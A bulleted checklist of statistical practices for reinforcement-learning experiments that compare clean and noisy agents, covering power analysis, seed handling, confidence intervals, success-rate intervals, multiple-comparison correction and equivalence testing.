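- Run a pilot to measure the spread, then use a power calculation to choose the number of runs. Henderson and colleagues decline to recommend a fixed number and suggest power analysis instead. For a loss of 20%, 36 runs per condition is a reasonable starting point, and a study that can afford only three or five should limit its claims to collapses.
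- Choose the agent's settings on one set of seeds and produce the published scores with another. Give the clean agent as much tuning as the noisy one, and include every run, even those that failed.
- Publish the final score of each run, along with the code and settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises saving enough information to repeat each seed, but warns that runs on graphics processors may still not match bit for bit.
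- Give a confidence interval for the difference between clean and noisy scores. Colas and colleagues describe two ways to do this: Welch's t-test and the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed runs, with repetition, at least 1,000 times. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of runs to work with, since three runs allow only ten different samples.
- Give the share of runs that succeeded, with an interval. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, 50 successes out of 50 yield an interval from 92.9% to 100%. By the same method, three out of three would yield 44% to 100%.
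- Correct for the number of comparisons. With 48 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 91%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 48 tests this roughly doubles the number of runs needed.
- Before claiming that an agent tolerates a noise level, state the largest acceptable loss in advance and run an equivalence test against it.
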